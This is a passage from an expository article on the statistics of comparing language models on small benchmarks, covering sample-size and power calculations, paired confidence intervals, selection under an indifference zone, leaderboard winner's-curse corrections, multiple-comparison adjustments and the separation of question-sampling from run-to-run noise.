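Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed. The exact sign test needs somewhat more items because it is stricter than the formula assumes. The numbers are for independent items, so a test with several questions about each contract would have to be larger.

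A tester with a fixed budget can rearrange the formula to find the minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap the test would reliably detect. At 20% disagreement, it is about 12 points for 100 items and 5.6 points for 500. For 30 items, the formula gives just over 20 points, more than the largest gap possible at that disagreement rate.

Miller's example concerns a 3-point gap. He assumes scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models. The formula then gives 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03² ≈ 969 questions, so he concludes that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000. He mistakenly derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores. That correlation gives a variance of 1/12, which would require 727 questions, while a variance of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third. His advice is reasonable as a round number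 for graded scores, but a pass/fail test would need 1,740 questions if the models disagree on 20% of them.

He also invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how such an analysis can change the choice of model. Dreadnought wins on two of three benchmarks, so a buyer who counted wins would choose it. But its 3.1-point lead on 164 programming problems has an interval from 7.2 points ahead to 1.0 behind, and its lead on a multilingual mathematics test is equally uncertain. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.8 points, and this is the only one of the three differences that chance doesn't easily explain.

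### An older warning about small gains

The problem predates today's chatbots. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), Card, Henderson and colleagues examined how often language researchers' tests were large enough to detect the improvements they reported. They compared models with McNemar's test. Like the sign test, it uses only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. For large samples, the test statistic is usually the squared difference between the two models' win counts, divided by the total number of wins.

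Much of their evidence came from GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. The researchers collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and estimated the smallest gain that each task's test set could detect with 80% power, given the best model in May 2020:

| Task | Test items | Minimum detectable gain | Average claimed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (resolving pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
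| MRPC (recognizing paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the average claimed gain was far below what the test could reliably detect. Most of the papers reported no significance test on these data. Card and colleagues estimated that about half of the claimed improvements would have been significant, and that 46% came from comparisons with adequate power. These estimates are rough because they had to predict the disagreement rates and typical gains from past results, but for WNLI and MRPC the shortfall is too large for errors in those predictions to matter much.

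In their worked example, the test has 500 items. The new model alone is right on 6% of items and the old one alone on 4%, so the models disagree on 10% and the true gap is 2 points. The power is only about 25%, and a significant result exaggerates the gap by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, the power rises to nearly 80% and the exaggeration falls to a factor of 1.1. The original 500 items would be enough if the true gap were 4 points, or if the models disagreed on only 2.5% of items.

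Comparisons based on human ratings were smaller still. In 41 papers from a 2019 conference, 69% of the experiments had people rate 100 items or fewer. Card and colleagues simulated the most common design, with three raters and 100 items. With as much variation in ratings as in most of the data sets they examined, that design had enough statistical power to detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more.

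To plan a better test, a researcher needs an estimate of the disagreement rate. The two accuracies only narrow it down, since models that are right 80% and 70% of the time could disagree on anything from 10% to 50% of items. One solution is to use earlier results on similar items. Card and colleagues found that, for models submitted to the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD 2.0, agreement rates on the practice questions predicted those on the final test almost perfectly. A pilot evaluation can also give a rough figure. Six disagreements in 30 items give a Wilson interval of about 10% to 37% for the disagreement rate, so proving a 10-point gap would take between 70 and 285 items. Despite that wide range, the department can conclude that 50 items won't be enough and 300 probably will.

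The planning has to come before the test. Card and colleagues point out that calculating power afterwards from the observed gap gives no information beyond the p-value. They also warn against adding items and rechecking until the result is significant, because a tester who continues long enough will get a significant result even when the two models are equal.

### Which interval to use for a small paired test

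A p-value shows only whether chance could easily explain the lead. An interval for the gap is more useful because it also shows how large or small A's advantage could be. But bootstrap intervals are as unreliable here as for a single score, and they shrink to zero width if the two models never disagree.

Arawjo compared interval methods on artificial pass/fail data, including some very lopsided pairs of models, and on small samples from real benchmarks. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the true gap. Bowyer and colleagues proposed the Bayesian paired method.

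| Data | Items | Bootstrap | May–Johnson, adjusted | Bayesian paired | Bonett–Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 15 | 62.9% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Artificial | 30 | 76.4% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Artificial | 100 | 88.6% | 95.5% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Real benchmarks | 15 | 83.0% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Real benchmarks | 30 | 91.0% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Real benchmarks | 100 | 95.5% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.8% |

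Arawjo chose the Bonett–Price interval because it contained the true gap at least 90% of the time in every setting. The adjusted May–Johnson interval is the narrowest of the three reliable methods and contains the true gap close to 95% of the time on average, but in its worst setting it did so only 80% of the time, which Arawjo considered unacceptable. On the artificial data, the Bonett–Price interval averaged 26 points wide, compared with 21 for May–Johnson. A tester rarely knows in advance whether two models will produce a pattern that May–Johnson handles badly, so the wider interval is the safer default.

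It is also easy to calculate. The method adds one imaginary win for each model, adds two to the number of items, and then applies the ordinary paired formula:

a = (A's wins + 1) / (n + 2),  b = (B's wins + 1) / (n + 2)

Interval = (a − b) ± 1.96 × √{[a + b − (a − b)²] / (n + 2)}

On the department's five contracts, A won one and B won none, so the interval runs from B being 33 points better to A being 62 points better. Arawjo did not test samples this small. If A wins five of 30 items and B wins one, the interval runs from B being 4 points better to A being 29 points better. If A wins 15 of 100 items and B wins 5, the most typical result in the example, the interval runs from A being 1 point better to A being 19 points better.

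### Choosing is cheaper than proving

By these standards the department should mark about 150 contracts before it says that A is better. But it has to buy one of the two models whatever the result, and a significance test gives no guidance on which to buy when the result isn't significant. Statisticians noticed this problem long ago in trials of crops and drugs. Milton and Rizvi observe that testing whether several treatments are equal is often inadequate when the experimenter wants to find the best one.

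In 1954 the statistician Robert Bechhofer proposed an alternative to testing whether the averages are equal. The experimenter decides how probable a correct ranking should be when the true averages differ by specified amounts, then calculates the sample size needed. In the simplest version, every option gets the same number of trials and the experimenter picks the one with the highest observed average.

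The experimenter must first choose the smallest difference worth caring about. Any smaller gap falls in the "indifference zone", where the experimenter doesn't mind which option wins. Hong, Fan and Luo (2020), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, explain why the method needs such a limit. As two options become more alike, the chance of picking the better one falls towards 50%, so no fixed number of trials can guarantee 95% success for every possible gap.

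For two models, the number of items needed to pick the better one with 95% probability is approximately:

n = 1.645² × (r − δ²) / δ²

This is the earlier formula with 1.645 in place of 2.80, because the measured gap only has to fall on the correct side of zero. The change reduces the number of items needed by nearly two thirds. At 20% disagreement, the department needs about 50 items if it cares about gaps of 10 points or more, 215 for 5 points and 600 for 3 points. If it accepts an 80% chance of choosing correctly, about 14 items are enough for a 10-point gap, compared with 150 for an 80% chance of proving which model is better.

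A probability of correct selection treats all mistakes alike, although choosing a model that is 1 point worse matters much less than choosing one that is 15 points worse. Expected loss, which Hong and colleagues call expected opportunity cost, takes this into account by multiplying the chance of a wrong choice by the size of the gap. The table shows the result for a 50-item test at 20% disagreement, with a coin toss after a tie:

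| True gap | Chance of choosing the worse model | Expected loss of accuracy | Extra errors over 10,000 contracts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 44% | 0.44 points | 44 |
| 2 points | 38% | 0.75 | 75 |
| 5 points | 21% | 1.07 | 107 |
| 10 points | 5% | 0.52 | 52 |
| 15 points | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7 |

When the gap in accuracy between two models is small, the test picks the better one only slightly more often than a coin toss would, but a wrong choice loses little accuracy. When the gap is large, the test is almost always right. The average loss is greatest at a gap of around 5 points, where it is only about one point of accuracy. For any test of reasonable size, the greatest average loss is roughly 0.17 × √(r/n), which is 1.4 points for 30 items and 0.8 for 100.

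The same reasoning has led researchers to recommend smaller experiments in medicine and marketing. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, propose enrolling enough patients to make the chosen treatment nearly as good as the best one, instead of enough to reach conventional statistical power. Their approach limits the expected loss without requiring prior beliefs about which treatment works better.

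Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, study companies that try two versions of an email or web page on some customers, then use the more successful one for everyone else. In one example, a company with a list of 59,404 people sends each of two subject lines to 8,910 of them, then sends the winner to the rest. If the two versions are equally good, wrongly concluding that one is better costs the company nothing, because it would have earned the same from either. But a larger test shows more customers the worse version when there is one. In all three of their applications, the most profitable test was much smaller than a significance test would require.

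That argument may not apply to a choice between language models, because Feit and Berman assume that putting the winner into use takes no money or effort. If the department already runs B, moving to A means rewriting prompts, retraining staff and checking the new system, and that work is wasted if A is no better. The department then needs evidence that A's advantage is large enough to justify the move, and merely scoring higher on 50 items doesn't provide it.

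The number of contracts matters as well. An average loss of one point means about 100 extra errors over 10,000 contracts but 100,000 over ten million. In Feit and Berman's model, the best test size for each version is:

n* = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)²

Here N is the total number of customers, s measures how much results vary from one customer to another, and σ measures how much the versions are likely to differ on average. If s is ten times σ, the best size is about 430 customers per version when N is 10,000 and about 4,900 when N is a million. The formula doesn't apply to the department, because its main cost is marking contracts and it can give every contract to both models, but its best test size also follows a square-root rule. In a large test of n contracts, the chance that the gap between the models is small enough to miss and the loss from missing it both shrink in proportion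 to 1/√n, so the expected loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Balancing that loss against a fixed cost per marked contract gives a best test size that grows with the square root of the number of contracts to be processed.

Accuracy can also be the wrong measure, because some errors do more harm than others. If A invents a notice period once in 200 contracts and B never does, A could be more accurate overall and still do more harm, and a 50-item test would probably not reveal the problem. The calculations also cover only two models, and choosing among many introduces further errors.

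A small test can justify a purchase without justifying a published claim. The department can accept a 21% chance of choosing wrongly between models 5 points apart because it bears the loss itself and the loss is small. A researcher who uses the same evidence to claim that A outperforms B passes that risk to readers, who may lose more from a wrong choice because they have more contracts to process or a working system to replace.

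## What changes when the choice is among many models?

Suppose the purchasing department tries ten models instead of two, and all ten have a true accuracy of 80%. Each has a 33% chance of getting all five contracts right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.328)¹⁰, or 98%, and on average about three will. A perfect score is weak evidence that a single model is good, and it is close to worthless as evidence for the best of ten, because ten mediocre models would almost always produce at least one perfect score.

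When several models have noisy scores, the highest score tends to be higher than that model's true accuracy. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions for oil leases. Each company bases its bid on its own rough estimate of what a field is worth, and the winner is often the company that overestimated most.

### How far the top score overshoots

If the errors in the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the largest of K independent errors averages κ standard errors (SE) above zero, where κ depends only on K. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.16 for forty. For ten equal models on 30 items:

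Expected inflation = κ × SE = 1.54 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 11 points

The best score will therefore be around 91%, although every model is right only 80% of the time. (An exact calculation, without the bell curve, gives 10.5 points.)

Real models tend to fail on the same items. Errors that all the models share don't change their order, so only the part peculiar to each model counts. If the models' results have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

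Expected inflation = κ × SE × √(1 − ρ) = κ × √(r / 2n)

The second version uses the disagreement rate r between equally accurate models, which a tester can observe. With a correlation of 0.5, two models that are both 80% accurate disagree on 16% of items, and the inflation for ten models on 30 items falls to about 8 points. The table applies the formula to models that are all 80% accurate:

| Models | κ | 30 items, independent | 30 items, correlation 0.5 | 100 items, correlation 0.5 | 500 items, correlation 0.5 |
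|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.1 points | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.5 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 6.1 | 2.7 |

The first few extra candidates inflate the winning score the most. Going from ten models to forty adds only about 40% to the inflation, but the tester then needs twice as many items to bring it back to the ten-model level. Arawjo's developer, who has 30 items and 40 combinations of models and prompts, could easily report a winning score that is 11 points too high.

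### A wrong winner and an inflated score

Trying many models can lead the department to choose the wrong one, and it can also inflate the winning score. The second problem can occur without the first. If ten models are equally good, the department can't choose wrongly, but the winning score is still badly inflated.

Suppose A is 80% accurate overall and B is 70% accurate, and they disagree on 20% of items. On 30 items, the department picks A 89% of the time. If A instead faces nine rivals like B, and every pair of models is about as correlated as A and B, a bell-curve calculation gives A only about a 60% chance of coming first, because any of the nine could outscore it by luck. With 100 items, A's chance against the same nine rivals is about 93%.

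Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show in *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art") how both harms depend on the gap between models. They simulated two models on 500 tasks. When the true gap was half a point, the worse model won 43% of the time and the winning score was about 1.2 points too high. When the gap was 10 points, the expected inflation was less than a hundredth of a point, because the better model almost always won, whether or not its score was lucky.

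A standard error for one model captures neither harm, even if the table prints one beside every score. It describes how the score of a model chosen in advance would vary from test to test, with errors that average out to zero. The winner can change from test to test, and it wins partly because its error was positive. With 100 items, a 95% Wilson interval contains the true accuracy about 94% of the time for a model chosen in advance whose true accuracy is 80%, but only 77% of the time for the top scorer of ten such models with independent errors.

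### Estimating the inflation from the results themselves

The formula with κ assumes that all the models are equally good. On a real leaderboard, a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores, some are close rivals and others are far behind. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation from the item-by-item results, using what statisticians call an m-out-of-N bootstrap:

1. Arrange the results in a table with one row for each of the N tasks and one column for each model.
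2. Draw m rows at random, with repeats allowed, where m is smaller than N. The default is N to the power 0.9, which means 268 rows for a benchmark of 500. Each row stays whole, which preserves the models' tendency to fail on the same tasks.
3. Score and rank all the models on the drawn rows.
4. Take the model that came first in this draw, and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn rows. Do the same for second place, third place and so on.
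5. Repeat the draw 5,000 times and average the differences for each place.
6. Multiply each average by √(m/N), because a small draw is noisier than the full benchmark, and subtract the result from the published score in that place.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw all N rows, but this treats the observed gaps between models as real. If two models are equally good and one got lucky on the benchmark, that model has an advantage in every draw, and the bootstrap underestimates how much luck affected the ranking. Smaller draws add enough noise to outweigh this advantage. If they are too small, though, they also hide real differences, and the method then subtracts too much.

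Xu and colleagues prove that the correction removes the main part of the inflation as benchmarks grow, provided that m becomes a negligible fraction of N. Their default m hardly meets that condition, since it is 54% of N at 500 tasks and wouldn't fall to 10% until a benchmark had ten billion tasks. The case for the method therefore depends on trials, which provide fairly good evidence for large benchmarks and mixed evidence for small ones.

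The paper's main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues, which had 173 entries in February 2026. Each entry is a model together with the software that lets it edit code. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Their estimated inflation under the method is 0.9 points, which gives a corrected score of 78.3%. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

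They applied the same method to 14 benchmarks in all. The correction to the top score exceeded one point in seven of them. These are some of the results, where the top tier is the group of leading models whose order the data cannot settle:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
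| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2, retail customer service | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and models, but the telecom leader is well ahead of the other models, and luck contributed little to its result.

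To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, picked the winner on one half, and scored it again on the other. They repeated this 200 times per benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the winner's average score on the first half differed from its average score on the second by 2.38 points. The correction reduced the difference to 0.73 points.

The two smallest benchmarks are the most relevant to pilot evaluations, since half of a 50-task benchmark is only 25 tasks. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, the winner's score was 7.8 points too high, and the correction removed only 4.6. On the airline test, the winner's score was 4.4 points too high, and the correction removed 5.9. With a few dozen items, the correction has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it can be off by several points.

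The same work gives a rule for how large a benchmark should be. Inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so N ≈ (δ/ε)² tasks should keep it below ε points, where δ is the inflation estimated on an existing benchmark times the square root of its number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimated inflation in first place is 1.12 points (the 0.9 above is an average over the two tied places), which gives δ = 1.12 × √500 ≈ 25. Keeping inflation to one point would take about 630 tasks, and keeping it to half a point would take about 2,500. These numbers are only a rough guide for planning, because the rule assumes that the same models compete and are nearly tied.

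The method also assumes that tasks are independent, but the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. Xu and colleagues tried a version that moves all tasks from one project up or down together. The estimated inflation barely changed, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. On the telecom test, where the tasks fall into three groups, the inflation rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. Twelve groups are few for such a calculation and three are far too few, so neither set of figures is reliable. But the size of a top tier depends on how the analyst treats related tasks.

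### Tiers and rank intervals

An analyst can give each model a range of ranks instead of a single rank. Xu and colleagues use the middle 80% of the places a model took across the draws. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified each have a range from first to sixth. To form tiers, Xu and colleagues go down the leaderboard and add each model to the current tier as long as all the ranges in it share at least one rank. All 13 entries in the top tier have ranges that include sixth place.

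Using the middle 95% of places instead would put 24 entries in the top tier, and using the middle 99% would put 29 there. This benchmark can't rank the models within a tier, but they may still differ in quality. The ranges summarize the draws and aren't guaranteed to contain the true rank 80% of the time.

Another approach does offer a guarantee. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) starts with confidence intervals for the gaps between all pairs of models, wide enough that there is, say, a 95% probability that every interval contains the true gap. If an interval excludes zero, the order of that pair is settled. If two of ten models are clearly better than model C and three are clearly worse, C's true rank must lie between third and seventh. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses such ranges to classify each model as inside the top three (for example),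 outside it or unresolved. For a buyer who wants a shortlist, that is often more useful than a rank.

The ranges get wider as they have to cover more comparisons. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes a range for one model, which needs only that model's comparisons with its rivals, from ranges for all the models, which need every pair. The range for one model is narrower, but it is valid only if the analyst chose that model before seeing the results. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the wider ranges hold for whichever models a reader picks out afterwards, and most readers look first at the winner. When the same paper ignores gaps of less than two percentage points, models that had been clearly separated overlap.

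### Forty-five comparisons at once

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and the department tests each pair with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect two or three "significant" differences. The chance of at least one is a little over 60%.

Multiple-comparison corrections make up for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each p-value must be below 0.05/45, or 0.0011. Holm's method does the same for the smallest p-value, but then compares the next smallest with 0.05/44, the one after that with 0.05/43, and so on until one fails. Both methods keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, and Holm's never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences, so it suits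 a first screening better than a published claim.

These corrections make it harder to detect differences between models on small tests. To reach 0.0011 on the exact sign test, a model must win at least eleven items and lose none. On 30 items with 20% disagreement, two models disagree on only about six. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the department would need about 320 items instead of 150. If it decided in advance to compare only the model it already uses with each of nine challengers, it would make nine comparisons instead of 45 and need about 250 items.

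*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a software library for such tests and applies it to nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points). The 0.8-point gap was between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in first place and GPT-4o in second.

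Without the correction, all three gaps would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. But only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. He notes that a paired test would probably find fewer gaps that could be due to chance. If the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, all three gaps would be significant even after Holm's correction. The example therefore shows that a correction can change whether a one-point gap is significant, even with 14,000 questions, but it isn't good evidence that these models were tied.

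A buyer who only has to pick a model doesn't need these corrections. They guard against false claims that one model is better than another, but they don't make the winner's score any less inflated.

### Tuning on the same few items

So far the department has tested each candidate once. In practice people run a test, look at the failures, rewrite the prompt and run the same test again. Each version of the prompt makes another candidate, so ten models with five prompts each make fifty candidates.

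Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated testing equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of about 60%, on 500 items. On average, the best of three prompts scored 1.5 points above its true accuracy, and the best of fifty scored 4.0 points above. When one team tried fifty prompts and another tried three, the first team reported the higher score 94% of the time. The number of prompts each team tries can therefore decide a comparison between two systems.

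Their correction, SIREN, begins after tuning ends. The tester freezes a shortlist of prompts and randomly splits a fresh set of items in half. Scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, and the estimate is the weighted average of the scores on the other half. The tester averages the estimates from ten such splits. A bootstrap over the items then gives a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the weights.

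The choice of weights matters a great deal. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 90% gets only 22% more weight than one that scores 70%, so the estimate is close to the average of the whole shortlist. On mathematics questions with randomly generated prompts, the best prompt's score was 3.1 points above the reference value for this weighted mixture. Most of that gap seems to be the best prompt's real advantage over a typical one rather than a winner's curse. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the accuracy on new data of the rule it was meant to estimate, the average errors were 0.22 points for the best prompt's score and 0.24 for SIREN. A department that will use a single prompt needs an estimate of that prompt's accuracy, which these weights don't provide.

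The damage is much greater when the items are few and the tuning is automatic. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model proposes four new versions, scores them on a small set of items that stays the same in every round, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out items.

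In the main study, the final score on a set of 16 items was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy, depending on the task and model. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' questions by topic, the measured gain for loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. In runs where the researchers scored every proposal on the held-out items, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were improvements, so the loops had many chances to keep a change that scored well by luck.

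Published tools for improving prompts have the same weakness. GEPA, which rewrites a prompt after examining its failures, reported a gain of 38.8 points on a question-sorting task when it used 16 items to choose between versions. The real gain was 19.2 points. On Banking77 it reported 18.8 points for a real gain of 1.2. (These are the scores GEPA uses internally. Its developers reported their own results on separate test items.)

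Still, a small set can guide a search to large improvements even when it is useless for measuring them. Here, 16 items were enough to find a gain of 19 points. GEPA did no better with 256 items, partly because the small set let it try about ten times as many versions within the same budget. In the researchers' own loops, however, the larger set raised the real gain on the question-sorting task from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of two models.

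### What each remedy costs when items are few

The most direct remedy is to score the winner on held-out items. The new score is unbiased no matter how many candidates the tester tried, as long as nobody uses those items to choose among them. Hu and Tang found that scoring a loop's first and last instructions on 64 held-out items removed the average bias in its reported gain. The typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7, still about as large as many of the gains people hope to measure.

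Holding out items leaves fewer for choosing the model. Suppose the department has marked 30 contracts and sets 15 aside. If A is 10 points better than each of nine rivals, the chance of picking it falls from about 60% to 43%. The held-out score then has a standard error of about 10 points. For ten equal models with a correlation of 0.5, the winner's inflated score on all 30 contracts also has a typical error of about 10 points, counting both bias and random variation. The split would therefore remove the upward bias without making the score more accurate overall, and the department would be less likely to pick the best model. Hu and Tang saw no benefit from a similar split in their loops. Choosing on one half of a small set and confirming on the other ended 1.6 points below keeping the best scorer, although that difference could be chance.

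If the department labels new contracts after choosing a model, it can use all 30 of its original contracts to make the choice. This requires more labeling, but only the chosen model has to be run on the new contracts.

Shrinkage needs no extra items. It moves the winner's score towards the average of all the candidates, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread between scores is noise. If true accuracies vary with a variance of s² and each model's own error has a variance of e², the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is, on average:

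h = s² / (s² + e²)

Suppose the ten models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points. On 30 items, with a correlation of 0.5 between models' results, the noise in the scores (e) has a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, so the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences (h) is 0.48. The winner will typically score 11 points above the average model, and a little over 5 of those points reflect higher true accuracy. On 100 items, h rises to 0.76.

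But the department doesn't know s. It can estimate s by subtracting the estimated noise from the observed spread, but with ten models the result is very rough. When Hu and Tang estimated h from single runs with 16 items, the estimate typically varied by 0.12 to 0.21 from one run to another. Shrinkage also rarely changes the winner. If every model answered the same items and has about the same noise, all the scores move towards the average by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change.

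The bootstrap correction costs only computing time, but it requires the item-by-item results of every candidate, including the ones that somebody tried and discarded. It doesn't improve the choice either. Xu and colleagues compared it with the alternatives on 100 simulated benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with 472 tasks and 173 models whose true accuracies they knew:

| Method | Average error left in the winner's score | Typical error |
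|---|---|---|
| No correction | +1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated splitting into halves | +0.06 | 1.64 |

The last method randomly splits the tasks in half 200 times and averages how much the winner's score drops from the half used to pick it to the other half. It then scales that drop down to the full number of tasks and subtracts it from the winner's score, so every task can still be used to choose the model. Shrinkage did poorly here, probably because the 173 models ranged so widely in ability that nearly all of the winner's lead looked real. It might do better on a shortlist of similar models. Even the best correction reduced the typical error by only about a fifth, because the winner's score also varies for reasons unrelated to selection.

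With 30 contracts and ten models, the department is best off using all 30 to choose a model and assuming that the winning score is several points too high. The formula κ × √(r/2n) gives a rough upper limit on this inflation, because real differences between the models would make it smaller. If the department must know whether the winner meets its standard of one error in twenty, it has to score that model on new contracts.

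## What varies besides the choice of examples?

If the department gave model A the same five contracts again, A might get four right instead of five. The standard errors calculated earlier already include this run-to-run noise, because each answer in a single-run test is a random draw. They leave out the effects of the prompt and the grader, which all the answers in a test share.

### One score, two sources of noise

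Suppose that 60% of the department's contracts are easy, and A always gets them right. The other 40% are hard, and A gets any one of them right on half of its runs. Its true accuracy is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, as in the earlier examples. The law of total variance splits the variance of a single score into two parts:

Total variance = variance of the items' expected scores + average variance between runs of the same item

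The first part is question-sampling noise. An easy contract has an expected score of 1 and a hard one 0.5, so the variance around the average of 0.8 is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. The second part is run-to-run noise. It is zero on easy contracts and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on hard ones, which gives 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 overall. The two parts sum to 0.16, which equals θ(1−θ) for an accuracy of 80%.

If the department runs each of N contracts K times and averages the results, only the second part shrinks with K:

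Standard error = √[(0.06 + 0.10/K) / N]

| Contracts | Runs of each | Answers to mark | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 17.9 points |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 11.8 |
| 5 | unlimited | unlimited | 11.0 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.7 |

Rerunning a model on the same five contracts doesn't add contracts to the sample. If a tester enters the 50 answers from ten runs into the ordinary formula as if they came from 50 contracts, the standard error comes out as 5.7 points instead of the correct 11.8. There is also an 8% chance (0.6⁵) that all five contracts are easy, in which case A would score 100% on every run, and more runs would never show that it fails on a fifth of all contracts.

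Miller calculates how much averaging repeated runs reduces the variance of a test score when the model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With one run per item, run-to-run noise makes up two thirds of the variance. Averaging K runs multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/K)/3, so two runs remove a third of it, four runs remove half, and no number of runs removes more than two thirds.

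### Reruns help more when comparing two models

Suppose B also gets every easy contract right but succeeds on only a quarter of its attempts at hard ones. Its accuracy is 70%. A alone is right on 15% of contracts and B alone on 5%, so the disagreement rate is 20% and the variance of the difference is 0.19, both the same as in the earlier comparison of A and B.

The expected gap between the models is zero on easy contracts and 25 points on hard ones, so question-sampling noise is only 0.4 × 0.25² − 0.1² = 0.015. The remaining 0.175 is run-to-run noise, 0.10 from A and 0.075 from B. Pairing removes most of the question-sampling noise because both models do worse on the same contracts, but the randomness in each model's answers remains.

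With ten runs of each model, the variance falls from 0.19 to 0.015 + 0.0175 = 0.0325. The sample-size formula then gives about 26 contracts, instead of 150, for an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point gap. The models have to produce 520 answers instead of 300, but a person has to work out the correct notice period for only 26 contracts.

A single run can't show whether the department is in this position. Even if A and B each gave the same answer every time, A alone could be right on 15% of contracts and B alone on 5%. The results of one run would look the same, but all of the variance would be question-sampling noise, which reruns wouldn't reduce.

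*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses a method called all-pairs comparison, which compares every pair of models tested on a benchmark using their item-by-item results. For each pair, it calculates the total variance of the difference in results and, where each model answered the items several times, how much comes from question sampling and how much from run-to-run noise. Across more than 100,000 pairs on many benchmarks, run-to-run noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from question sampling was typically less than half the standard error from reruns. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth.

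Wang's example of what this can achieve is HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the table shows how large a measured gap must be to count as significant:

| Comparison | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
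| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Pairing alone or averaging alone lowers the significance threshold only to 8 points, because each leaves the other source of noise in place. For an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true gap has to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

Wang also found that the total noise is easy to predict. On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models of similar ability is about p(1 − p), where p is their accuracy. The standard error of a paired gap is therefore about the same as that of one model's score. For 30 items at 80% accuracy, it is 7.3 points. Readers can use this estimate to check a published comparison that gives no error bars.

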